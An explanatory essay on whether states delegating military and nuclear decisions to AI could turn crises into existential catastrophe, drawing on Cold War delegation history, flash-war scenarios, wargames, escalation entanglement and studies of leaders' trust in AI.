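# Could wars between states that delegate decisions to AI become an existential risk?

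## What delegation and existential risk mean here

States increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help watch their rivals, advise their commanders and direct force, and several of those states have nuclear weapons. Scholars of international security and researchers who study threats to humanity's survival have begun to ask whether this could turn a dispute between governments into a war from which humanity would never recover. This question combines two older ones, about how nuclear wars might start and how bad they could get, with a newer one about what changes when a machine's output replaces an official's judgment.

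For years, most of the debate about military AI was about weapons that choose their own targets on the battlefield. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that AI's role in the decision to go to war deserves the same attention. They think AI will soon, and inevitably, contribute directly to that decision. Governments already use it to analyse intelligence, technology companies now supply defence agencies with large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer, reason and act through language), and no state wants to assess a threat more slowly than its adversary. "Inevitably" is a strong word for a forecast based partly on what has happened in courts, hospitals and aviation, and Erskine and Miller concede that their proposal remains speculative. They largely dismiss fears that some future AI will escape human control, but they think today's AI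 could contribute to a threat to humanity's existence in one area, nuclear weapons.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a machine make, or in practice settle, a choice that an official or commander would otherwise make. With the least delegation, a machine only detects. For example, a satellite registers the heat of a missile launch, and an officer works out what the signal means. A machine can also recommend, by ranking targets or predicting how an adversary will respond. With more delegation, it acts unless somebody vetoes the action in time, and with full delegation it acts alone. Navies already accept full autonomy in one narrow setting. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke note in a study of military AI and global catastrophe that dozens of countries have for years protected their ships with guns that engage incoming missiles autonomously.

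Erskine and Miller use two broader categories, automated self-defence and decision support. In automated self-defence, a system calculates and carries out a response that itself amounts to resorting to war. Their examples are underwater or aerial drones whose encounters escalate into an unintended conflict, and automated replies to a cyberattack. In decision support, AI supplies assessments, options or recommendations while a person formally decides. Machines that detect or recommend fall under decision support, and machines that act fall under automated self-defence, whether or not a person can veto the action.

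The definition of delegation has to cover both formal transfers of authority and cases where a leader keeps the whole legal authority to decide but a machine settles the matter in practice. The second can happen even with a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a machine cannot act until a person approves the action. That person may know nothing about the situation except what the machine has reported, and may have only minutes to approve or refuse. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for errors in it. Erskine and Miller expect fluent language models to make this bias worse, because users will credit them with careful deliberation.

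### Deterrence and the shortage of time

Nuclear states rely on deterrence. Each tries to convince the others that retaliation would harm them more than an attack could benefit them. This threat is credible only if the state has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first strike and be used to retaliate. These are typically missiles on submarines at sea or on trucks that keep moving. When both sides trust their second-strike forces, neither has much to gain from striking first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the result as strategic stability, a condition in which no side feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. A state may still deliberately choose war under these conditions.

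Former Soviet planners have described lacking that trust. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects interviews with them conducted for the US Defense Department. Viktor Surikov, who had spent three decades building and testing missiles, said that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis, mainly because well-informed leaders doubted that their missiles and communications could survive an American attack and still respond. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, disagreed. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, he said that nobody on the Soviet side was capable of starting a nuclear war, and that the whole system aimed at launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands.

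Korobushin also said that satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but that the command treated an attack as confirmed only when radar had plotted the missiles' path, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. An order then took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, and the missiles could fire within 60 seconds. By his figures, the leadership had a little under 13 minutes to decide. Launch on warning saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but a false alarm could start the war the policy was supposed to deter. Podvig (1994) described launch on warning as a long-standing part of both American and Soviet strategy, even though both countries had also put weapons on submarines or mobile launchers.

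Missiles that survive an attack are useless if nobody can fire them, so nuclear command and control is an obvious early target. It consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter on how Soviet and Russian forces work, the Soviet system was so centralised that destroying the main command post and the top leaders could have prevented any retaliation. Both superpowers dealt with this vulnerability by deciding in advance which people or systems would act if their leaders could not.

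### Delegation before AI

The United States delegated nuclear decisions to people. In the mid-1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons in the air defence of US territory. He later approved broader standing orders, published in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). These let a few top commanders use nuclear weapons on their own authority when an attack left no time to consult the president or no way to reach him, an arrangement analysts call pre-delegation. The orders specified the circumstances, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. The orders for overseas forces mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks, so the commander in Europe could have answered a sudden conventional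 invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons. His authority to do so lapsed as soon as he could contact the president or a successor.

Eisenhower kept tightening the wording so that no commander would assume the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation". He intended only six or seven people to read the orders. Outsiders did not learn that such instructions existed until the early 1980s, and the Defense Department took nearly two more decades to release details. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson appear to have kept the arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, whose unnamed sources said in 1998 that some elements still existed. A government can evidently delegate the use of nuclear weapons for a generation without telling its public, so what governments say about which decisions they have handed to AI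 may also be incomplete.

Soviet designers automated more of the process in a system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) reconstructs it from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and from a test that US intelligence tracked on 13 November 1984. In Blair's account, the General Staff, the highest military body, first sends a coded message that switches on a radio station in a bunker and supplies part of the code that unlocks the missiles. The station can then work by itself. If its equipment detects both a break in contact with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby, it forms a launch order and transmits it to special rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order, and the missiles below fire without any help from local crews. A small team must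 be present at the station, but only to carry out certain mechanical procedures.

The Independent reported that other specialists at the time thought this unlikely but by no means impossible. The dispute since then has been only about how the launch order is formed. Korobushin said in December 1992 that a system was in place that would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button, though it was switched off and meant for use only in a crisis. Nine months later Surikov told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed such a trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it after Korobushin, his adviser, talked him out of it.

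*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* offers a way to reconcile some of this. In the original plan, a leader who saw the first signs of an attack could activate Perimeter early, and it would launch automatically unless it received an order to stop within a set period. This was a form of delegation with a veto. Planners gave up that mode because the stop order might fail, and by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed it. Instead, a person at the central command centre or a reserve one has to order the rockets' launch. The journalist Nicholas Thompson's 2009 account in *Wired*, as summarised by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, also leaves the final step to a person, a man in a hidden bunker with a launch button.

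A person probably did control the last step. Surikov gained nothing obvious by reporting that his superiors had rejected his design, whereas Korobushin had a reason to make retaliation sound certain, because he was explaining to an American why a strike on the Soviet leadership would have been futile. But the evidence is limited. According to the chapter's notes, almost no information about Russian command and control is public, and much of the chapter's account comes from a later book by Blair. A person's presence also doesn't settle how much the Soviet Union delegated, because somebody who turns keys when a panel lights up has much less control than somebody who can look at the evidence and refuse.

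None of these arrangements used AI in the current sense. Perimeter ran on fixed rules that engineers had written. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from patterns in its training data, which widens the range of choices a state could hand over. Fixed rules can detect that a bomb has gone off nearby, but a trained model can also estimate whether an adversary is about to attack, a much harder judgement that officials used to make themselves.

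### Existential and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe here means human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts a risk as existential if it threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides the possible outcomes into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and irreversible dystopia. A catastrophe can be existential without killing everyone. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an all-out nuclear war that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning.

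A global catastrophe is worldwide harm from which humanity can still recover, such as the death of a tenth of all people. Researchers set different minimum death tolls for it. Maas and colleagues use a million deaths across several regions within minutes to several years, and they cite an earlier definition that requires ten million. A nuclear war could kill many times either number and humanity could still recover.

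The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, illustrated the difference by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. He thought the gap between the two wars was bigger than the gap between peace and the first war, contrary to what most people think, because only the second war wipes out all the history that might have followed, perhaps a billion years of it. Greaves points out that whether he was right depends on disputed questions in ethics, including whether it is bad that people who might have lived never do. Even someone who rejects Parfit's ranking can use the distinction to see what a claim of existential risk has to establish. Bostrom thought one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually, even after a thermonuclear war had brought down global civilisation, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would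 fail.

### From a crisis to a catastrophe

For a dispute between states to end that way, four things have to happen. A crisis occurs. It becomes a nuclear war, or a war fought with weapons of comparable power. The war grows large. The large war proves unrecoverable. If each probability is conditional on everything before it, the risk is their product:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(crisis) × P(war, given a crisis) × P(large, given war) × P(unrecoverable, given a large war)

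Evidence that AI makes crises more violent bears on the second and third factors but not the fourth, and if the fourth is tiny, so is the product. Discussion of the risk centers on nuclear weapons for a related reason. Maas and colleagues judged that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause even a global catastrophe in the near term, given their cost and the number a state could build. They saw much more potential for catastrophe in combining AI with nuclear weapons.

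Delegation could change any of the four. A collision between two drones could start the crisis. During a crisis, the danger is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Advice from a machine could make a leader more or less likely to escalate, depending on how good it is. Much of the worry is about inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but doesn't expect the other to see the act as escalatory. Once war has begun, an automatic system might fire thousands of warheads where a surviving leader would have stopped. Whether humanity recovers depends more on smoke, climate and food, so delegation would affect recovery mostly by changing how many weapons are used and what they hit.

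A single arrangement can also push two of these factors in opposite directions, so more delegation does not always mean more risk, even without AI. A leader who trusts Perimeter to retaliate after his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, which makes war less likely. If war comes anyway, the same system makes a massive salvo more likely. American presidents accepted a similar trade-off. According to the National Security Archive, they authorised pre-delegation partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic nuclear exchange.

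Analysts of AI and war hold four broad views of the danger. One is that automated systems will react to one another faster than people can intervene, producing a flash war that no leader chose. Sceptics reply that leaders care too much about controlling escalation, especially nuclear use, to delegate the decision. Others worry more about AI finding a state's hidden missiles and submarines than about AI making decisions, because a state that expects to lose those weapons has a reason to strike first. The fourth view is that AI systems negotiating for governments could make commitments that take both sides outside the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both prefer to fighting, and into a war neither wants.

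## The case that automated decisions will escalate faster than leaders can act

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, described how a flash war might come about in an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Since at least the 1980s, countries have had automatic missile defences for attacks that arrive too fast for people to handle. Scharre expects this narrow area of machine control to spread over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side are fighting along a whole front. Commanders would still be able to change the drones' general instructions, but not to intervene in the moment.

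Automated decisions could escalate a conflict faster than leaders can act, even if no commander wanted that. Scharre cites Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. A military that waits for human approval might lose to one that doesn't, so both sides feel pressure to speed up. Scharre likes the idea of a speed limit on warfare but doesn't know how anyone would impose one.

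He expects large-scale war to exceed human speed in perhaps 30 or 40 years, and conflict between computer networks to do so much sooner. Physical limits will also remain, since a missile might take 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of missiles several hours, and even a lightning invasion days. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) is more dismissive, joking that war at machine speed will always be a decade away. But a flash war could be too fast for leaders even if it lasted hours. Kennedy and Khrushchev had 13 days in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a ten-hour war would leave far less time to work out what the other side meant.

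### From a collision to a nuclear strike

In *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (2024), James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy at the University of Aberdeen, gives a minute-by-minute account of a fictional flash war around Taiwan in 2030. At 6:30 a.m., a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with and sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel. Deepfakes and cyberattacks follow. The Chinese military's automated logistics start up, and some of its mobile nuclear launchers begin to move. At 7:20, an American AI system that advises on strategy treats all this as a serious threat and recommends a show of force. Five minutes later, the White House sends an autonomous bomber over the strait.

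A similar Chinese system detects a rise in American military communications and warns of a possible strike. At 7:45 it advises striking American forces first with conventional weapons, and Chinese commanders agree by 7:50. At 7:55 the American system recommends a limited nuclear response. The exchange that follows kills millions of people before both sides agree to stop.

Neither country in the story uses fully autonomous weapons, and leaders authorise the bomber flight, the Chinese attack and the nuclear exchange. But they lose the time between moves. Each system treats the other side's reactions as new evidence of hostility, even when its own advice provoked them. Washington intends the bomber as a deterrent, but the Chinese system classifies the activity around it as preparation for an attack. With a day between moves, an ambassador could have asked what the flight was for, or Beijing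 could have waited to see whether the Americans stopped too.

Johnson's earlier essay, *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023), argues that this kind of restraint is especially hard to communicate at machine speed. A government in a crisis often has to show that it will fight if necessary but is holding fire for now. Even if there is clear evidence of the other side's intentions, leaders may have no time to take it in. Scharre has a related worry about orders like "defend yourself, but don't start a war". An officer can work with such an order, but Scharre isn't confident that a machine would understand the consequences in the same way.

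The last step in the chain is pressure on nuclear forces. If a government thinks a disarming attack may be minutes away, waiting looks dangerous, even if the evidence is poor. Maas and colleagues point out that AI could add to this pressure without any role in nuclear command, by speeding up the conventional fighting or disrupting an electricity grid that the command system depends on. Even a mistaken belief about what a rival's AI can do might add to it. They also distinguish inadvertent escalation from two other routes to nuclear war: accidental escalation, in which nobody makes a deliberate and properly informed decision to launch, and catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets two nuclear states against each other, for instance by interfering with their command systems.

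Johnson offers the scenario as an illustration, not a prediction, and concedes in the earlier essay that the argument is mostly deductive because there is so little evidence about nuclear escalation. The scenario also assumes that both countries have put AI for strategic decisions into their nuclear command networks before testing is finished, and that leaders accept drastic advice within about five minutes. If the White House had waited an hour before sending the bomber, the escalation might have stopped there. But if leaders would behave this way, the scenario shows that a person's approval at each step wouldn't be enough to prevent a flash war.

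### When reactions grow and when they fade

Speed by itself doesn't make a conflict grow. Suppose two automated systems take turns, and each answers with k times the force of the other's last move. If the first move has size 1, then after n rounds:

size of the latest move = k^n

If each round takes 30 seconds, ten rounds take five minutes. If k is 1.2, so that each side hits back 20% harder, the latest move is then about 6.2 times the size of the first. If k is 0.8, it is about a tenth of the size. Whether the exchange grows depends on k, but speed affects how far it has gone by the time somebody steps in. If leaders needed ten minutes instead of five, the k = 1.2 exchange would reach about 38 times its starting size before they acted. At one round a day, the same exchange would take ten days to grow about sixfold, and diplomats could spend those days trying to bring k down.

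The two sides needn't have the same k. If one answers each attack with 1.5 times the force it received and the other with 0.7 times, every pair of moves multiplies the force by 1.05, so the exchange still grows, though slowly. A cautious state can calm the exchange only if the two values of k multiply to less than 1. Against an opponent at 1.5, it would have to answer with less than two-thirds of the force it received.

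k depends partly on what a system is for. A ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile doesn't fire back at the attacker, so its k is close to zero, which helps explain why decades of automatic missile defence haven't produced a flash war. A system ordered to destroy the launcher has a much higher k, and one allowed to strike other nearby bases has a higher one still. Goals may matter as much as permissions. In a few wargame runs with AI players, reported in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), the two sides found ways out of a crisis until the designers told one of them to settle the dispute on its own terms.

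Mistakes can also raise k. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, warns that an opponent may mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A state's fear for its nuclear weapons also affects how much automation it will accept. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that states with more confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. That reasoning gives more cause to worry about states with small or vulnerable arsenals.

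A single fixed k is a simplification, because weapons run out, commanders change the rules, and some attacks matter far more than others of the same size.

### The 2010 flash crash

The usual evidence that automated systems can push each other out of control comes from the stock market. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, American share prices began to plunge, losing nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for a penny, while shares in some other companies were priced at $100,000. Lewis's *Flash War* blames high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell faster than any person can follow.

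The American market regulators' inquiry found a more mixed cause. An investment firm had started a program to sell about $4 billion of stock-index futures at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, buyers came back, and most share prices had recovered by about 3 p.m.

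The collapse supports the flash-war argument because no program malfunctioned. Each followed rules that its owner thought sensible, and their interaction caused the collapse. No owner could have found this danger by testing one program alone. The problem would be worse for militaries, which can't test their systems against an enemy's real ones before a war.

The analogy is weaker for stopping the escalation, because an exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it and can halt them all at once. It can also cancel trades afterwards, as exchanges did that day with many of the most absurd ones. Scharre argued in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. No common authority can halt rival armies, and the one that stops first risks being hit while it waits. The Center for Ethics and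 the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania concludes that if a crash could happen in a tightly regulated market, a flash war could erupt even more rapidly.

That conclusion seems too strong for most kinds of war. Trading programs all act on the same prices within fractions of a second and can sell more contracts almost instantly, while armies need time to move their forces. Armies can also automate their defences and keep attacks under human control, whereas a high-frequency trading firm has to automate everything to make money. The analogy fits cyber conflict much better. Scharre notes that Russian cyberattacks have taken down parts of Ukraine's digital infrastructure within seconds.

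Rival governments could still agree on ways to slow escalation before a crisis. Breaking Defense (2024) describes options that Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, drew up, ranging from an American statement of new norms to extensive negotiations with China. He and Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, had experts play out these options in an imagined South China Sea crisis, with large uncrewed forces on both sides. But unlike a trading halt, which traders can't opt out of, such an agreement lasts only as long as both governments choose to keep it.

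### What happened in RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes a wargame between partly automated forces. Players directed China on one side and the United States and Japan on the other, in a future East Asia where both sides had many autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give these systems. Junichi Fukuda recounts the game move by move for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan.

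China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser, but this had little effect because the carrier wasn't modern enough to depend on the adviser. The United States and Japan then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous. China only watched at first, then followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The blockade baffled the American side and failed.

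After that, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent submarine hunters, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died yet when the allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleet, causing damage and casualties, and declared victory when the ships withdrew. The game ended there, though the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

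RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals to de-escalate. In Fukuda's account, though, it is hard to see that speed played a part in the turning points. The American side couldn't see the purpose of a blockade that an AI had devised. China could regard sinking an uncrewed ship as a low-risk move. People on the allied side decided to kill a submarine crew. These events are better evidence that automation leads to misunderstandings than that it causes escalation too fast for people to stop. The most automated step, switching the ships' defences to full autonomy, provoked no response.

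RAND also judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to fire, which was roughly how the United States and Japan operated in the game. China did the reverse, leaving many decisions to AI while its sailors were at risk, so its moves were harder to interpret and its losses harder to accept. But the safer arrangement left the allies reacting to China, which decided when to escalate. A commander who studied this game might well conclude that delegating more decisions to AI gives an advantage.

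One game can't establish much. Fukuda warns that the results depend on the participants, and other players might have ignored the cargo ship or sunk the submarine sooner. Nobody ran a matching game without autonomous systems, so we can't tell how much of the escalation those systems caused. The game also used imagined future systems, so its outcome partly reflects how people in 2020 expected such systems to behave.

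A later set of games came closer to an experiment. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says that nobody had properly tested the claims about flash wars and other AI risks. In 2023 its researchers put 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, in charge of a fictional nuclear state whose rival was threatening an ally. They randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that they told only one group how advanced the rival's AI was. The rival's scripted moves escalated over three rounds from a diplomatic crisis to widespread conventional strikes.

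The groups didn't differ significantly in their crisis strategy or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In both groups, most players combined diplomacy and economic pressure with military moves, and looked for ways to slow things down. But in the final round, players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't know hit back harder with conventional weapons, hoping a decisive blow would end the fighting.

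With only 29 players, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect. More importantly, CSIS varied what the players knew about their rival's AI, not how fast any machine acted, and the players had time to talk things over. The results count against the idea that a rival's AI will make experienced officials panic, but they are little evidence about a loop that leaves officials no time to talk. The harder conventional strikes are some evidence for the flash-war view, since they suggest that k rises when a state can't tell what its opponent's machines will do.

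### Would a conventional clash reach nuclear weapons?

Probably the best objection to treating flash wars as an existential risk is that a flash war between drones, ships and missiles wouldn't have to become nuclear. Governments that would trade conventional fire have overwhelming reasons to stop before using nuclear weapons. In 1965 the strategist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability–instability paradox. When two states can each destroy the other, all-out war becomes less likely, but smaller clashes look safer and may become more common. On the dominant reading, which Johnson calls the red-line model, the risk that such clashes will end in all-out nuclear war is negligible.

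A 2019 clash between India and Pakistan provides some evidence for this. That February, after a bombing killed 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir, India launched airstrikes inside Pakistan, and Pakistan struck back and shot down an Indian jet. False stories spread so widely that the two countries still disagreed afterwards about whether Pakistan had also lost a plane. But the fighting stopped, perhaps partly because each government could tell its own public that it had won.

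Johnson prefers a different reading, the brinkmanship model, which builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance". A state can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because that would be suicidal, but it can take steps that make an unintended one more likely and wait for its opponent to back down. Better technology may not make this safer. Johnson borrows a comparison from the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which better brakes don't make a game of chicken safer because the drivers go faster to be equally frightening. This is a good reason to think the risk isn't zero, but it can't be used to estimate how big the risk is.

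A more concrete reply is that nuclear and conventional forces increasingly share the same aircraft, missiles, satellites and communications, an overlap that analysts call entanglement. Hersman (2020) lists many examples in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*. Every nuclear-capable aircraft in the American, Chinese, Russian, Indian and Pakistani forces also supports conventional missions. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, so an enemy who sees one coming can't tell which kind it carries. Early-warning systems once used only to detect a nuclear attack now also help in fighting conventional wars, which gives an enemy a conventional military reason to destroy them.

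James Acton, whose argument Hersman draws on, calls one result "misinterpreted warning". One side attacks a radar or satellite to win a conventional battle, and the other side, having lost part of its view of incoming missiles, may conclude that a nuclear strike is next. Hersman thinks that such cases undermine the traditional picture of escalation as a steady climb up a ladder, which had 44 rungs in the strategist Herman Kahn's version. Hersman instead proposes a "wormhole", a sudden passage from a low level of conflict to a strategic one. The feedback example leaves out such jumps. With k at 0.8, the exchange would seem to be dying down, but one small strike on the wrong satellite could still count as an attack on a nuclear deterrent.

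At the end of another of Johnson's scenarios, Chinese drones that are out of contact with their controllers cripple an American aircraft carrier. The United States responds with a limited conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan Island where China also keeps its nuclear submarines. China takes the strike as an attempt to destroy its sea-based nuclear deterrent, attacks American bases in Japan and Guam, and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the ocean near Hawaii as a warning. Each government thinks its response is proportionate.

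Automation could make such mistakes more likely, because a system that ranks targets by their value in the conventional battle would put shared radars and communications near the top. Experts who spoke to Hirsh (2025) for *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* said it is increasingly hard to keep decisions about nuclear targeting and escalation separate from conventional ones. Some of the CSIS players also worried that if they cut their rival's communications, its AI would work from old information and might give its leaders even worse advice.

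So a flash war could become nuclear without any state handing over the launch decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand over that decision, but still lists machine speed among three ways AI could make leaders more likely to choose war.

Entanglement is well documented, but nobody has seen a misinterpreted warning lead to nuclear use. A government that lost its satellites could still wait if it trusted its submarines to survive, so the danger is probably greatest for states without that confidence. Separating nuclear and conventional forces again would reduce the danger. But a two-year CSIS study that Hersman cites concluded that the United States can't rely mainly on separation, because the two forces now depend too much on each other's sensors.

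## The case that leaders will keep the decision

Johnson's Taiwan scenario works only if presidents and generals will act on a machine's advice to strike within about five minutes. Peter W. Singer, an American writer on technology and war, thinks real leaders would not. In a June 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, he argues that governments are unlikely ever to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, and that he doesn't think a leader would blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. He still thinks AI is making nuclear war more likely through its effects on the people who decide.

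### Why leaders would refuse

Singer argues mainly that leaders would keep the launch decision for political reasons. Using nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and politicians are usually confident in their own judgement. Nobody expects a president to let an AI pick a Supreme Court justice, which matters far less. A democratic leader who proposed handing over the launch decision would also face public outrage, since only 3% of Americans think we should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Singer thinks autocrats would be even less willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. On this view, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping found it easy to agree in 2024 to keep AI out of launch decisions because neither would ever have considered letting AI make them.

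Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, agrees that most leaders will keep the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he writes that leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis so that they can control any use of nuclear weapons. He is less sure about autocrats, who often distrust their own soldiers. Those soldiers might secretly oppose the regime and disobey an order to launch, and an algorithm would reduce the number of people the ruler has to rely on.

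Singer and Horowitz could both be right, because a ruler can keep the decision to launch while automating the work of the people who carry it out. The ruler would give up no power, but fewer officers would be able to question a mistaken order.

Leaders' reluctance to delegate also depends on whether they expect to be alive and in contact with their forces. Eisenhower doubted that he would be, so he gave a few commanders authority to use nuclear weapons. He kept the orders secret, so voters could not object to them. The Soviet record supports Singer's argument better, because planners gave up the mode in which Perimeter would fire unless somebody stopped it. But they had plainly considered it, and the idea still has supporters. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) mentions two writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs its own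 dead hand system.

Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that a state might give up control on purpose because doing so could make its threats more believable. NATO might doubt a Russian nuclear threat, for example, because carrying it out would invite a devastating reply. A system that would fire automatically, whatever the consequences, removes that reason for doubt. To test this, they surveyed over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public about an imagined crisis in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. They told respondents, at random, either that people controlled the Russian weapons or that a system would launch them automatically if it detected an intervention.

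In Schwartz and Horowitz's survey, members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe a Russian nuclear threat when it was automated. MPs were nine points more likely to support backing down from the automated threat, although on average they didn't find it more believable. If about half of the MPs read each version, nine points is around five people, which could easily be chance. The result for the public is firmer, but the survey told people that the system existed. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince NATO of that without revealing how the system worked. Russia could also bluff, which would bring some of the benefit without the danger and so give it less reason to build the system. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. They worry more about a leader who is losing a war and willing to gamble.

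### What a military would gain

Horowitz separately argues that armed forces want their systems to work. Modern militaries test new equipment strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI is already a key obstacle to adopting it in the American military. Militaries also like full control of their weapons, especially those that could cause mass destruction. An early-warning system that might mistake something harmless for a missile attack has little appeal to them because they would have to live with the results.

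Nuclear war is an especially hard case because nobody has data from one, so developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as another key problem. For example, a model trained on how a rival's submarines behave in ordinary years might misread them in a crisis, when they put to sea for protection. Singer adds that opponents would try to fool any such system by manipulating its inputs, and researchers have found it very hard to make AI resistant to this.

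Leaders might still use such a system. The missing data are a good reason not to trust it, but they also make its flaws hard to demonstrate. It could pass every test in peacetime and fail in its first real crisis. A language model will also produce fluent answers to questions about a nuclear crisis, whether or not those answers are reliable.

Singer also thinks militaries would gain little from AI's speed in a nuclear war. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, then hunted for hidden missiles and drones before Iran could fire them. AI is useful for finding and hitting thousands of small, moving targets, but nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. Singer also cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions.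 This is only modest evidence, because secret projects might not appear in published requests.

The argument about targets works well for retaliation against cities and fixed bases, but less well for missiles on trucks and submarines, which move. It also leaves out warning, where speed matters most. Even with a finished target list, a leader has only minutes to work out whether an attack is real.

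### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

The danger of a warning system depends partly on how much its users trust it. Horowitz expects that trust to go through three stages. At first, people overestimate a new technology, so automation bias is strong. He considers this the most dangerous stage, and many people think AI is in it now. Then, perhaps after accidents, people become disappointed and trust the technology less than it deserves, even though it has improved. He calls this a trust gap and gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones that already worked well. In the third stage, calibration, experience brings people's expectations into line with what the technology can do.

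The risk of an accident differs at each stage. Suppose an old warning system produces ten false alarms a decade and officers catch nine of them, so one gets through. A new AI system produces only two. If officers trust it so much that they catch only one false alarm in ten, an average of 1.8 get through, so an accident becomes more likely even though the new system is better. If they distrust it and keep the old system, one still gets through. If they adopt it and check as carefully as before, the average falls to 0.2.

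Horowitz presents the three stages as a simplified model, and he notes that some technologies skip the early hype and that accidents can make users abandon a technology they had begun to adopt. A bigger problem with applying the model to nuclear warning is that calibration comes from experience, and warning officers see very few alarms and, so far, no attacks. AI developers also replace their models often, so officers may learn how far to trust one version just before another replaces it. Training could partly substitute for experience. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it, and that group could include many senior leaders.

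### Six routes to a major war

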